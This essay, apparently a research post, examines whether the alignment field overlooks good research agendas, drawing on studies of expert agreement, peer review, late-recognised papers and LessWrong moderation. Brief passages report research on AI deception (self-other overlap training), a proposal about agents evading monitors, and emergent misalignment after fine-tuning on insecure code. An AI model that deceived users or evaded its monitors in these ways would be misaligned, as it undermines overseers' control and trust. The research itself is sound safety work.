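I suspect an author's standing mostly determines whether a contrarian text gets a careful reading, and the text's content then determines what people say about it. Christiano and Hubinger both organised their replies around the claims they were answering, and DeepMind's researchers worked on the part of Soares's argument they could make precise. A famous author who complained only in general terms would probably have got more comments than an unknown one, but less useful ones.

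A variant of the proposed experiment on promotional wording could separate the two explanations. Researchers would use agendas by both well-known and unknown authors, present each as a correction of the field to some readers and as an extension of earlier work to others, and show the author's name to half of each group. If agendas get replies because of their author's standing, hiding the names should close most of the gap between well-known and unknown authors, and the framing should matter little. If they get replies because they contradict the field, the corrections should get more replies even when readers don't know who wrote them. Framing could also help well-known authors and hurt unknown ones, in which case averaging over both kinds of author would hide the effect. Hiding names would not always work, because some authors are easy to recognise; many forum readers could identify Yudkowsky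 from a paragraph.

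## Whether experts can tell good alignment proposals from bad

Some people think the field neglects good agendas, some think most neglect is deserved, and others think novelty is over-rewarded. They all assume that a careful reader can tell roughly how good a proposal is. If careful readers often reach opposite verdicts, we can infer little from an agenda's rejection or success. Few people have measured how often alignment researchers agree about proposals, and the best evidence comes from an attempt to test AI models.

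### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals, so they needed human judgements for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It first inferred what questions might have motivated 93 real proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship. The team added some questions of its own and settled on 45. Claude then wrote many proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering left three per question, or 135 in all.

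Each proposal was under 300 words and described a problem, research questions, an expected result and an approach. One was about whether an AI agent gets better at evading its monitors when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

The judges were ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They came from the MATS fellowship and from Constellation, an independent research centre. Four of them judged the three proposals for each question, in three steps:

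1. Each researcher worked alone. They scored every proposal from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time alignment researcher), and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.
2. The four split into two pairs. Each pair talked through its disagreements, for about four minutes per proposal.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores.

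The team then compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is a better test than comparing partners, who have just talked and may agree because one persuaded the other. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
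| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Working alone, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than coin tosses would. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

Baig and colleagues think the conversations added real information, because averaging a confident researcher's first score with the partner's first score, without a conversation, gave only 57% agreement. But agreement rose from 59% in 70 comparisons before discussion to 68% in 58 comparisons after, and a nine-point gap between samples that small could easily be chance.

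Discussion may also have changed how confident researchers were. A researcher who learns that a colleague disagrees may drop from strong to medium confidence, which leaves the easier cases in the strong group. Agreement in that group would then rise even if nobody changed their mind about a proposal. One researcher also supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. No proposal appears more than ten times. Researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the chosen answer about 77% of the time. In most of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both, so the team measured agreement by drawing a score for each proposal separately and checking which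 was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The team picked all these pairs because the answer seemed clear, so neither figure measures how well experts would agree about an ordinary set of proposals.

### Agreement as a correlation

Studies of peer review usually report correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that one reviewer's opinion perfectly predicts another's, and 0 that it is no guide at all. We can convert agreement into a correlation with one assumption. For any two proposals, each researcher has an opinion about how much better the first is than the second. Suppose that over many pairs of proposals two researchers' opinions follow a joint normal distribution. Each researcher's opinions then form a bell curve, centred here on zero, and a single number r, the correlation, describes how closely the two move together. The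 probability P that both researchers prefer the same proposal is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. If r is 0, they agree half the time, and if r is 1, they always agree. Solving for r gives r = sin(π(P − 1/2)), so 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 and 68% to about 0.54. These are approximations, because the real scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5 and the team left out ties.

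The correlation of 0.54 covers only the comparisons in which a researcher felt sure, about a fifth of those made after discussion, so it shouldn't be quoted as the reliability of alignment experts in general. This figure and the one for researchers working alone are also imprecise. Even if we treat the comparisons as independent, which they weren't, the data fit a correlation from just below zero to about 0.26 for researchers working alone, and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for the confident comparisons.

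Even with low agreement, each researcher could be doing noticeably better than guessing. Two people who each pick the better proposal 62% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 0.62² + 0.38² = 53% of pairs. If each is right 80% of the time, they will agree on 68%. Researchers could also be worse than their agreement suggests. If all ten had learned the same mistaken view of which methods work, they would often agree on the wrong proposal, and *TASTE* can't detect this because nobody carried out the proposals.

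### What they disagreed about

The team recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Confusing text accounted for 6%, doubts about whether the proposal answered the question for 5%, and various other causes for the rest.

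In one case, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. By the end they understood each other, but both kept their original rankings.

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or earlier work that people didn't know about. Authors can prevent some of these by writing more clearly and briefly summarizing earlier work, and a conversation can resolve many of the others. Another 44% came from differences in what people expected and how they weighed considerations, and better writing won't do much about those. For example, a reader who expects planted faults to always be easier to spot than real ones needs evidence from the fault-planting group.

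In the 92 selected pairs, researchers on the panel tended to prefer the proposal that AI models rated as more novel, the opposite of the novelty penalty at the medical school. But they had been told to mark down ideas that a well-known paper had already covered.

### From short proposals to whole agendas

A model generated all 135 proposals, imitating the kind of project that established organisations already run. Each was a plan for an empirical project of about four months, not a whole research agenda. A full agenda gives readers more information to judge by but also more to dispute, including whether the problem it addresses matters, so agreement about agendas could be higher or lower than 53%.

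The filtering probably lowered agreement, because Claude wrote 80 candidates for each question and the three that survived were among the better ones. Nearly three quarters of the scores were 2s or 3s. Researchers will disagree more about which of two similar proposals is better than about whether a good proposal is better than an incoherent one. These results are therefore more relevant to a funder choosing among applications that all look competent, and they don't show that LessWrong's moderators are guessing when they reject the weakest submissions.

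Baig and colleagues also tried a harder test, with proposals of about 500 words. Researchers compared proposals from the team's elaborate system for prompting Claude with paraphrased human proposals, and with proposals Claude had written without the system. Each side won about half the time in both comparisons. The raters agreed with each other only about half the time, so the team attributed the result mostly to noise, though the proposals could also have been equally good. These raters had no discussion stage and didn't report their confidence.

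In December 2025, the team slipped two AI-written proposals into a real selection meeting for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written them.

### AI models as judges

Of the nineteen AI models tested on *TASTE*, the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched it on 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

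Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 points. When both proposals answered the same question, models often favoured the one that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

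Comparing the best model's 60% with people's 77% slightly favors the people. The team chose pairs on which a researcher felt sure after a conversation, and the researchers who checked the answers had also had a conversation first, while the models judged without any discussion. On unselected pairs, researchers working alone were also close to chance, so the test doesn't show that a model judges worse than a single expert does on a first reading.

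In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues asked twelve models the easier question of whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took the plans from 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to the ICLR conference, removed the results, and compared the models' answers with reviewers' soundness scores. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the plans that reviewers had considered sound and 74% of those they had considered unsound. When told to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the unsound plans, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. Sternlicht and colleagues found the same sensitivity to instructions when models judged novelty. If a funder used such a model for triage, the wording of the prompt would largely determine the rejection rate.

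### Two committees and the same papers

Conference reviewers have more evidence to judge, since they read finished papers with results. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of them, and one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewing was better than chance, but not by much. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

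*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the average scores of the two 2021 committees correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Discussion within each committee barely changed how much the two committees agreed.

The correlation of 0.58 isn't directly comparable with the 0.09 from *TASTE*, because each committee's score was an average over several reviewers, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. If single reviewers correlate at 0.25, averages of four correlate at 4 × 0.25 / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57. By the same formula, if single readers correlate at 0.09, reaching that level would require averaging the scores of about 13 independent readers.

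Arbuzov and colleagues estimated the correlation between individual reviewers' ratings at ICLR by fitting a statistical model to five years of public first-round ratings. The correlation fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for the 2027 conference, whose reviews appeared in November 2026. A correlation of 0.19 means that two reviewers agree on 56% of pairs. The alignment researchers, at 53%, did about as well with a short plan and six minutes as current ICLR reviewers do with a full paper. The difference is well within the margin of error.

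Suppose, in the model, that reviewers' ratings had such a correlation and ICLR accepted 32% of its 2027 papers by average first-round rating. If it then started again with fresh reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with 32% if papers were accepted at random. A paper in the top tenth would be rejected one time in four, compared with one in eight in 2023. "Top" here refers to whatever the reviewers' opinions have in common, so a prejudice they share would count as quality.

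Up to 2025, disagreement among a paper's reviewers stayed roughly constant, while high ratings became rarer and more papers ended up close to the cutoff, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline. In 2027 ICLR also moved to a coarser rating scale, and papers had fewer reviews when the data were collected. In the model, these two changes account for most of that year's decline in the quality of the accepted list.

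The ICLR data also show why agreement after a discussion can mislead. In 2025 the recorded ratings of two reviewers of the same paper correlated at 0.15 before authors replied and reviewers conferred, and at 0.33 afterwards. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar changes in ratings without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, and the share of selected papers that deserved their places fell from 61% to 58%. Real replies from authors can correct mistakes, so the actual effect on selection may have been better. Still, a funder whose reviewers discuss proposals in pairs should check whether separate pairs reach the same verdict, as Baig and colleagues did.

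### Ratings compared with results

Researchers can test reviewers' accuracy only by waiting to see what happens to the work. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, later looked up the papers' citations. Reviewers' scores did not predict citations for accepted papers, but they did to some extent for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this pattern supports quickly rejecting clearly weak proposals more than finely ranking the rest.

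Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang tested judgements of plans more directly in "The Ideation–Execution Gap" (2025). In an earlier study, researchers in natural language processing had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, without knowing the source of each idea. For the 2025 study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from either the model or an expert. Each spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind.

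Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. Judging by the scores from reviewers who saw the results, the first reviewers had been too impressed by plans that read well. Those later scores were still opinions, and the projects were far smaller than an alignment agenda. But the ideas were assigned at random, so better researchers could not have chosen the experts' ideas.

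*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used measured results instead of reviewers' opinions. It set eight machine-learning problems on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. A human expert or an AI model chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The final score came from test data that the person or model choosing the experiments never saw. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts set the standard.

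The main measure was computing time. If an expert needed 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

Leading models can therefore choose experiments better than good human researchers, yet they do little better than chance at predicting which proposals alignment researchers will prefer. Perhaps the two tasks need different skills. Researchers' preferences may also be a poor guide to which proposals would work, in which case a model with excellent judgement could still score badly on *TASTE*. Testing this would require carrying out a sample of the *TASTE* proposals.

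*TasteVal* gives every participant the same problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick, clear feedback. Researchers writing an agenda have to choose the problem themselves, which may be the harder part. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The fault-planting group could find out within weeks whether its estimate of uncaught faults is accurate. Whether it chose a good problem depends on whether companies that know this estimate will run their AI agents more safely, and for now a funder can judge that only by asking people for their opinions.

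## How many good agendas are lost

The number of good agendas a field loses depends on how many are proposed, how often they pass a quick first look, and how well careful readers then judge them. Nobody has measured any of this for alignment, but invented figures can show which quantities matter most and where views of the field's habits differ.

### A thousand proposals

As an invented example, suppose people send in 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are good. A strict filter at the first look passes 60% of the good proposals and 5% of the poor ones on to a careful reading. A looser filter passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones.

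| | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals found | 12 | 16 |
| Good proposals lost | 8 | 4 |
| Poor proposals passed on | 49 | 196 |
| Careful readings needed | 61 | 212 |

The looser filter finds four more good proposals but requires 151 additional careful readings. At five hours a reading, each additional good proposal takes about 190 hours to find, compared with an average of 25 hours for the 12 that the strict filter finds. That is about five weeks of full-time work, which seems worthwhile for an agenda that could guide several years of research.

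Careful readers also make mistakes, though, and these may be a bigger problem than the time spent reading. If they approve 80% of the good proposals they read and 20% of the poor ones, they would approve about 10 good and 10 poor proposals after the strict filter, and about 13 good and 39 poor ones after the looser filter. The share of money spent on poor agendas would rise from half to three quarters for a funder who backed everything these readers approved. Real readers may be less accurate than this, since the alignment researchers in *TASTE* rarely agreed when they worked alone.

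People who think the field ignores good unfamiliar agendas would say that 60% is much too high. If readers screen out unknown authors and slow methods, and so pass only 20% of the good proposals, the strict filter loses 16 of the 20. Defenders of the field's habits would say that 2% is too high. If only two proposals in 1,000 are good, each extra good proposal the looser filter finds takes about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

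Critics of novelty claims would doubt that the strict filter stops 95% of poor proposals. If fashionable names raise the share that gets through from 5% to 15%, careful readers will spend 490 hours on 98 more poor proposals. That is nearly two thirds of the time the looser filter would have needed to find four more good ones.

A more accurate first look would help much more than a looser one. If it passed 80% of the good proposals and still only 5% of the poor ones, finding the four extra good proposals would require only four extra readings.

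### What an author can infer from silence

Suppose good proposals get a real reply half the time and poor ones a fifth of the time. Then 10 of the 20 good proposals and 784 of the 980 poor ones get no reply, so the chance that an unanswered proposal is good is 10/794, or about 1.3%. That is only slightly below the 2% chance for any proposal, so nearly all the reason to doubt an unanswered proposal is that few proposals are good to begin with.

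If a proposal gets a reply, even a critical one, the chance that it is good rises to about 5%, because readers rarely bother to criticise poor proposals.

If 95% of good proposals received a reply, getting none would be strong evidence against a proposal, and an unanswered one would have only about a 0.13% chance of being good. An author who tries a second forum and again hears nothing learns a little more. With the original figures, the second silence lowers the chance to 0.8% if the two audiences are independent, and lowers it less if the same people read both forums.

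### Papers that science recognised late

Some good work goes unnoticed for a long time. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara and colleagues searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which attract few citations for years and then suddenly attract many. Earlier studies, which used arbitrary cut-offs, had concluded that such papers were rare.

Ke and colleagues gave every paper a score instead. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its publication year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year between, they measured how far its citations fell below the line and divided that shortfall by the year's citations, if there were any. The score is the sum of the results, so early citations lower it. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One with no citations in its first ten years and 20 in the next scores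 90, well above the 33 or so needed to be in the top 1%.

The scores showed no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The highest score belonged to a 1906 paper on adsorption whose citations took off in 2002. Citations of Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, took off the same year. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics took off in 1994, so even having a famous author doesn't guarantee quick recognition.

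The recognition often came from another discipline. Of the thousand highest-scoring papers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own subject. For example, few people noticed Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group until network scientists used its data to test their methods about 30 years later. If alignment is similar, the people most likely to see the value of a neglected agenda may not read alignment forums.

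Late citations don't always mean that science lost something. Pearson's method was laborious without computers, so few researchers could have made much use of it in 1910. People may also have used some of these papers for decades without citing them. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that citation habits differ across disciplines and periods, which makes scores hard to compare.

Waiting for late recognition would be a poor strategy anyway. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), a paper's chance of ever being recognised falls quickly the longer it goes with almost no citations. An alignment agenda recognised after 50 years will probably be too late to help.

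### Outsiders who stayed away

A field can also lose work that nobody submits. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 3,076 narrow subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who had worked in them and were still active in research. It compares these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

After a scientist's death, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the new authors had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but drew on different literature. Among their papers, the number that ended up in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not rise, so some of the work that had been missing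 was good.

The scientists had rarely controlled grants or journals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels, and only three edited journals. But the rise was larger for more eminent scientists, at about 13% for those with above-median citations and 4% for the rest. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The filter calculation leaves out such losses because it starts with submitted proposals.

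The outsiders didn't publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues therefore couldn't say whether science as a whole gained, and they drew no policy conclusions. They also warned against applying the results outside the life sciences, and suggested that a dominant figure might help a very young field by getting people to share assumptions and methods. Alignment is young enough for that to matter, but it also has a few very prominent researchers, and nobody knows how many people decided not to propose something because one of those researchers had already dismissed the topic.

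### What happened to unusual agendas in alignment

Conjecture designed Refine, its 2022 incubator, to produce agendas that the alignment field wasn't producing on its own. It paid aspiring researchers to spend three months in London developing their own ideas. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* had argued that newcomers who start alone struggle to get any feedback.

Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, had wanted participants to leave with radically different agendas. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, he counted no successes by that standard among the five. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were close to established approaches, and one was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment.

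Shimi attributed much of this to how he had chosen and taught participants. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so he had little chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought participants should have spent more time early on learning the state of the art and looking for gaps in their understanding of the problem. By the end he doubted the program's goal, because training people to invent new agendas left the next generation to work out what would solve alignment. He was pleased with other results, including about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

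Refine had only five participants, too few to support a strong conclusion. Even if each had a 40% chance of success, there would be an 8% chance that none succeeded, and three months is a short time to invent an agenda. Refine also tried to create new agendas rather than rescue neglected ones. Its results are weak evidence that radically different agendas are scarce, at least among people who already read the field's websites.

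AE Studio, which had argued for pursuing many neglected approaches, developed one of its own. The idea came from neuroscience research showing that people with psychopathic traits, who are more likely to deceive, have less overlap between their neural responses to their own pain and to other people's. The company introduced its method in 2024 in *Self-Other Overlap*, with support from a Foresight Institute grant. The method trains a model on pairs of short texts that differ in whether they are about the model or someone else, until the model's internal activity is similar for both.

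In the main test, the model recommends a room to a burglar who wants to steal something valuable. An honest answer helps the burglar, while a deceptive one sends him to the room with the cheap object. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) reported that the training reduced deceptive answers from 73.6% to 17.2% in a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters. The abstract listed by NeurIPS gives a much higher starting rate, with a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%. The team also tested models with 27 and 78 billion parameters.

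Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom AE Studio had thanked for comments on its first post, wasn't convinced. A model choosing a room for itself gives the obvious, honest answer, and he found it unsurprising that the model would give Bob the same answer once training had made its internal activity the same in both cases. He also pointed out that the team hadn't compared its method with ordinary fine-tuning or shown that it worked on realistic deception. If pushed too far, the method would be harmful, since an AI should be able to tell a user's request for a sandwich from its own wish for one.

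Mike Vaiana, one of the paper's authors, replied that the training texts didn't say which room held what. The training also pushed the two kinds of internal activity towards each other without favouring either, so he would have expected a mixture of honest and deceptive answers. Instead, the answers became mostly honest, across different models and repeated runs. He agreed that the team should probably compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning in future, and that it hadn't shown that the effect generalises robustly. The team had only set out to learn whether the method worked at all.

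The field did pay attention to self-other overlap, which got a grant, a presentation at a NeurIPS workshop and detailed criticism from an expert. Evidence of uptake is harder to find. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 15 people work full-time on AE Studio's broader programme, but four of the five people it names are authors on the company's own papers. It is still unclear whether self-other overlap is a good agenda, and the missing comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would help to settle that.

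An agenda that the field first dismissed and later adopted would be better evidence of a loss, or at least of a delay. Using AI to help align AI isn't quite such a case, because Evan Hubinger defended it when John Wentworth counted it among newcomers' bad ideas. A clear case would be an agenda that several researchers rejected in writing and others later adopted for the reasons its author originally gave.

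### Ideas that no human paper shared

If the field mostly misses opportunities, the ideas nobody pursues should be about as good as the ones people do pursue. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison using AI-written ideas. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing, none of them alignment, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. A language model then checked which proposals overlapped with papers published between January and August 2026.

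Eleven reviewers rated 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which was which. They saw a title, an abstract and a structured summary of each. Half of the proposals overlapped with a human paper, and half of the papers overlapped with a proposal. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

| | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals that matched a human paper | 66.2 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
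| AI proposals with no match | 61.5 | 46.6 | 37.9 |
| Human papers that matched an AI proposal | 74.5 | 69.0 | 50.0 |
| Human papers with no match | 76.3 | 72.4 | 49.0 |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The scores for feasibility and expected success support this, but the overall ratings barely differ. Each group had only 48 documents, so the gaps could also be due to chance.

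The result probably doesn't apply to neglected human ideas, because the study didn't include any. The AI agents didn't anticipate the unmatched human papers, but people had still thought those papers worth writing, and they scored about as well as the matched ones. The comparison between papers and proposals is also uneven, because researchers usually drop failed projects before writing them up, whereas nobody had tried the AI proposals. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered the proposals' scores.

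Eight months is also a very short time for calling an idea neglected. The finding is more relevant to LessWrong's moderators, who now have to sort through AI-written posts. It gives them a weak reason to expect less from a chatbot's idea when no human researcher has had a similar one.

### Why the known losses are a minimum

We know about Pearson's and Zachary's papers because somebody eventually used them. Ke and colleagues searched a database of 35.2 million papers but analysed only the 22.4 million with at least one citation. Some of the other 12.8 million may be good, but searching for late bursts of citations can't find them.

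Suppose historians found ten good alignment agendas that the field had ignored and later recognised. If the field eventually recognises one in five of the good agendas it ignores, it ignored about 50, and about 40 are still lost. If it recognises nine in ten, only about one is still lost. Historians can't observe the share that is eventually recognised, so they would know only that the field had ignored at least ten good agendas.

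Even this minimum holds only if the agendas were already good when first proposed. A later researcher may have added the part that made an idea work. Someone else may also have found the same idea independently, which Robert K. Merton thought was usual. In that case, the idea was delayed rather than lost.

A minimum number of lost agendas also doesn't show what share of the agendas the field ignored were good. Ten good ones among 100 would be a serious failure, while ten among 100,000 would be hard to avoid. We won't learn which is closer to the truth by collecting more stories of late recognition.

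### Re-reading what LessWrong rejected

To estimate how often good agendas are lost, researchers would have to judge again a sample of what the field turned away. LessWrong's public log of newcomers' rejected posts makes this fairly easy. *Rejected Content Section* announced the log in 2023. One reader who looked through it then found an article in Chinese, a video message for Eliezer Yudkowsky, short stories and many beginners' questions, and gained respect for the moderators. But some rejected posts are hard to judge. One moderator explained that he couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a newcomer's fiction was any good, and didn't have time to read it all.

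Researchers could draw 200 rejected posts about alignment from 2023 and 2024, along with 200 first posts that moderators accepted in the same months. They would remove the names, dates and votes, mix the posts, and have two experienced alignment researchers separately decide whether each one deserved further work. Without the accepted posts, the readers would know that every post had been rejected and would expect them all to be bad.

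If 2% of the rejected posts are good, the sample of 200 would contain about four good ones. Suppose each reader recognises 80% of good posts and mistakes 5% of poor ones for good. One reader would then pick out about three good posts and ten poor ones, which would make the moderators look much worse than they are. If a post counted only when both readers chose it, and their mistakes were independent, two or three good posts would remain and probably no more than one poor one. The estimate would still be rough, because four good posts in 200 are compatible with a true share of about 0.5% to 5%.

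Because the posts are old, researchers could also look for later work that succeeded with the same idea, a check that relies less on opinion. They would have to define "the same idea" before they started, since a vague post resembles many later papers.

The study couldn't count agendas that funders refused, published posts that got no reply, or ideas that people never wrote down. The readers might also share the moderators' blind spots, so at least some should come from other disciplines. If they found almost nothing worth pursuing, that would still be good evidence that most neglect of newcomers' posts is deserved. If they found several good posts, the moderators' recorded reasons would help show how many were lost through poor framing and how many because moderators misjudged the idea.

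## How to judge an unfamiliar agenda fairly

People can agree on how to judge a new agenda even if they disagree about how many good ones the field loses. A fair procedure applies the same standard to unknown and famous authors and leaves a record that others can check. It also has to be short, because readers have little time and most proposals are poor.

### Six steps for one reader

1. Restate the agenda in plain words, without praise or attack.
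2. List its claims separately.
3. Compare each novelty claim with the nearest earlier work, including work under other names.
4. Find the assumption on which most of the agenda depends.
5. Name the cheapest test of that assumption.
6. Record a decision and the reason for it.

The first two steps might take fifteen minutes, so a reader can do them before deciding whether to spend hours on the rest. Someone who stops there can still record "stopped after step 2, no time", so that the author doesn't mistake a lack of time for a rejection.

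Each step can go wrong, usually with a visible sign.

| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | The reader swaps the agenda for a familiar one | The author rejects the summary, or it fits another agenda just as well |
| List claims | The reader merges a modest claim with a bold one | Evidence for the modest claim turns up in support of the bold one |
| Compare | The reader searches only for the author's own terms | Every result comes from one community or from the last few years |
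| Find the assumption | The reader picks the easiest assumption to attack | Most of the agenda would survive if the assumption were false |
| Name a test | The agenda would pass whether or not it is right | Supporters and critics predict the same result |
| Record | The reason is vague, such as "not convincing" | The author can't tell what evidence would change the decision |

The group that plants faults in the work of AI agents claims that its estimate of uncaught faults is accurate, that nobody has used the method on AI agents, and that companies would act on the number. Most of this depends on planted faults being as hard to find as real ones. An easy test would be to plant faults in old software whose real bugs are well known, and compare how often checkers find each kind. A useful record of the decision might be: "We declined this for now because nobody has compared planted faults with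 real ones. We will reconsider if checkers find both at about the same rate."

Sending the restatement to the author costs one message and can catch misreadings, which caused about one in six of the disagreements in *TASTE*.

### Checking what is new

*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) examined how reviewers judged novelty in 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, selected because their reviews discussed novelty at length. These reviewers independently checked what the papers said about earlier work, pointed out missing comparisons, and distinguished new concepts from better implementations of old ones.

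But the reviewers didn't all check the same things. Half the reviewers of one paper looked mainly at its method and the others at its application, and they reached opposite conclusions. On a protein-design paper, reviewers who knew the field's history recognised an old technique that others took to be new. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed about its novelty only 62.8% of the time.

A reader can avoid some of the effects of novelty claims and framing by judging the method, the result and the application separately. For each, it helps to write down the closest earlier work and the difference the author claims, then any difference the reader can confirm.

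Afzal and colleagues also built an AI system to do this. It collects the papers an author cites, searches for others by keyword and picks the 20 most relevant. GPT-4.1 then compares the author's claims with those papers and writes an assessment. The system's conclusions matched a human reviewer's 75.3% of the time, more often than two human reviewers agreed with each other.

That figure is probably too high. The team designed the system's instructions by studying the same 182 papers it used for the test, and GPT-4.1 both condensed the human reviews into reference answers and graded the match. With a simple prompt, agreement was only 24.7%, another case of a model's novelty judgements depending heavily on the prompt. In a separate check, three PhD students preferred the system's assessments to human reviewers' in 36% of comparisons and called 41% a tie.

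The system was more favourable than the human reviewer on 16% of papers and less favourable on 3%, so its mistakes mostly favour authors. It also relies on authors' own citations. Keyword search alone found only 32% of the papers that the full system ranked highest. An author who reinvents error seeding without having heard of it won't cite it, so the system may miss it too.

I think a better use of a model is to give it the plain restatement from the first step and ask which other fields do the same thing and what they call it. The reader can then look up the papers it names instead of relying on its verdict. This can also find work that doesn't use the author's terms.

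### Asking people to predict the result

Once people have seen a result, many say they expected it. One way to avoid this is to ask researchers to predict the result before they see it.

The best-known example in alignment is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as choosing leading Nazis as dinner guests. According to an AXRP podcast interview (2025) with Owain Evans, who led the work, this happened about 6% of the time on questions the team had registered in advance and 20% of the time on questions selected because they showed the effect. Evans said his team found the effect by accident during another experiment, without a theory that predicted it.

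Some people on Twitter called the emergent misalignment result obvious. *On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces Evans's reply that the team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, and those researchers hadn't expected them. He confirmed this in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, but called it "a little survey" and didn't give the number of respondents. The survey is reasonable evidence that the result was new to researchers, but it doesn't show how unlikely they would have thought it.

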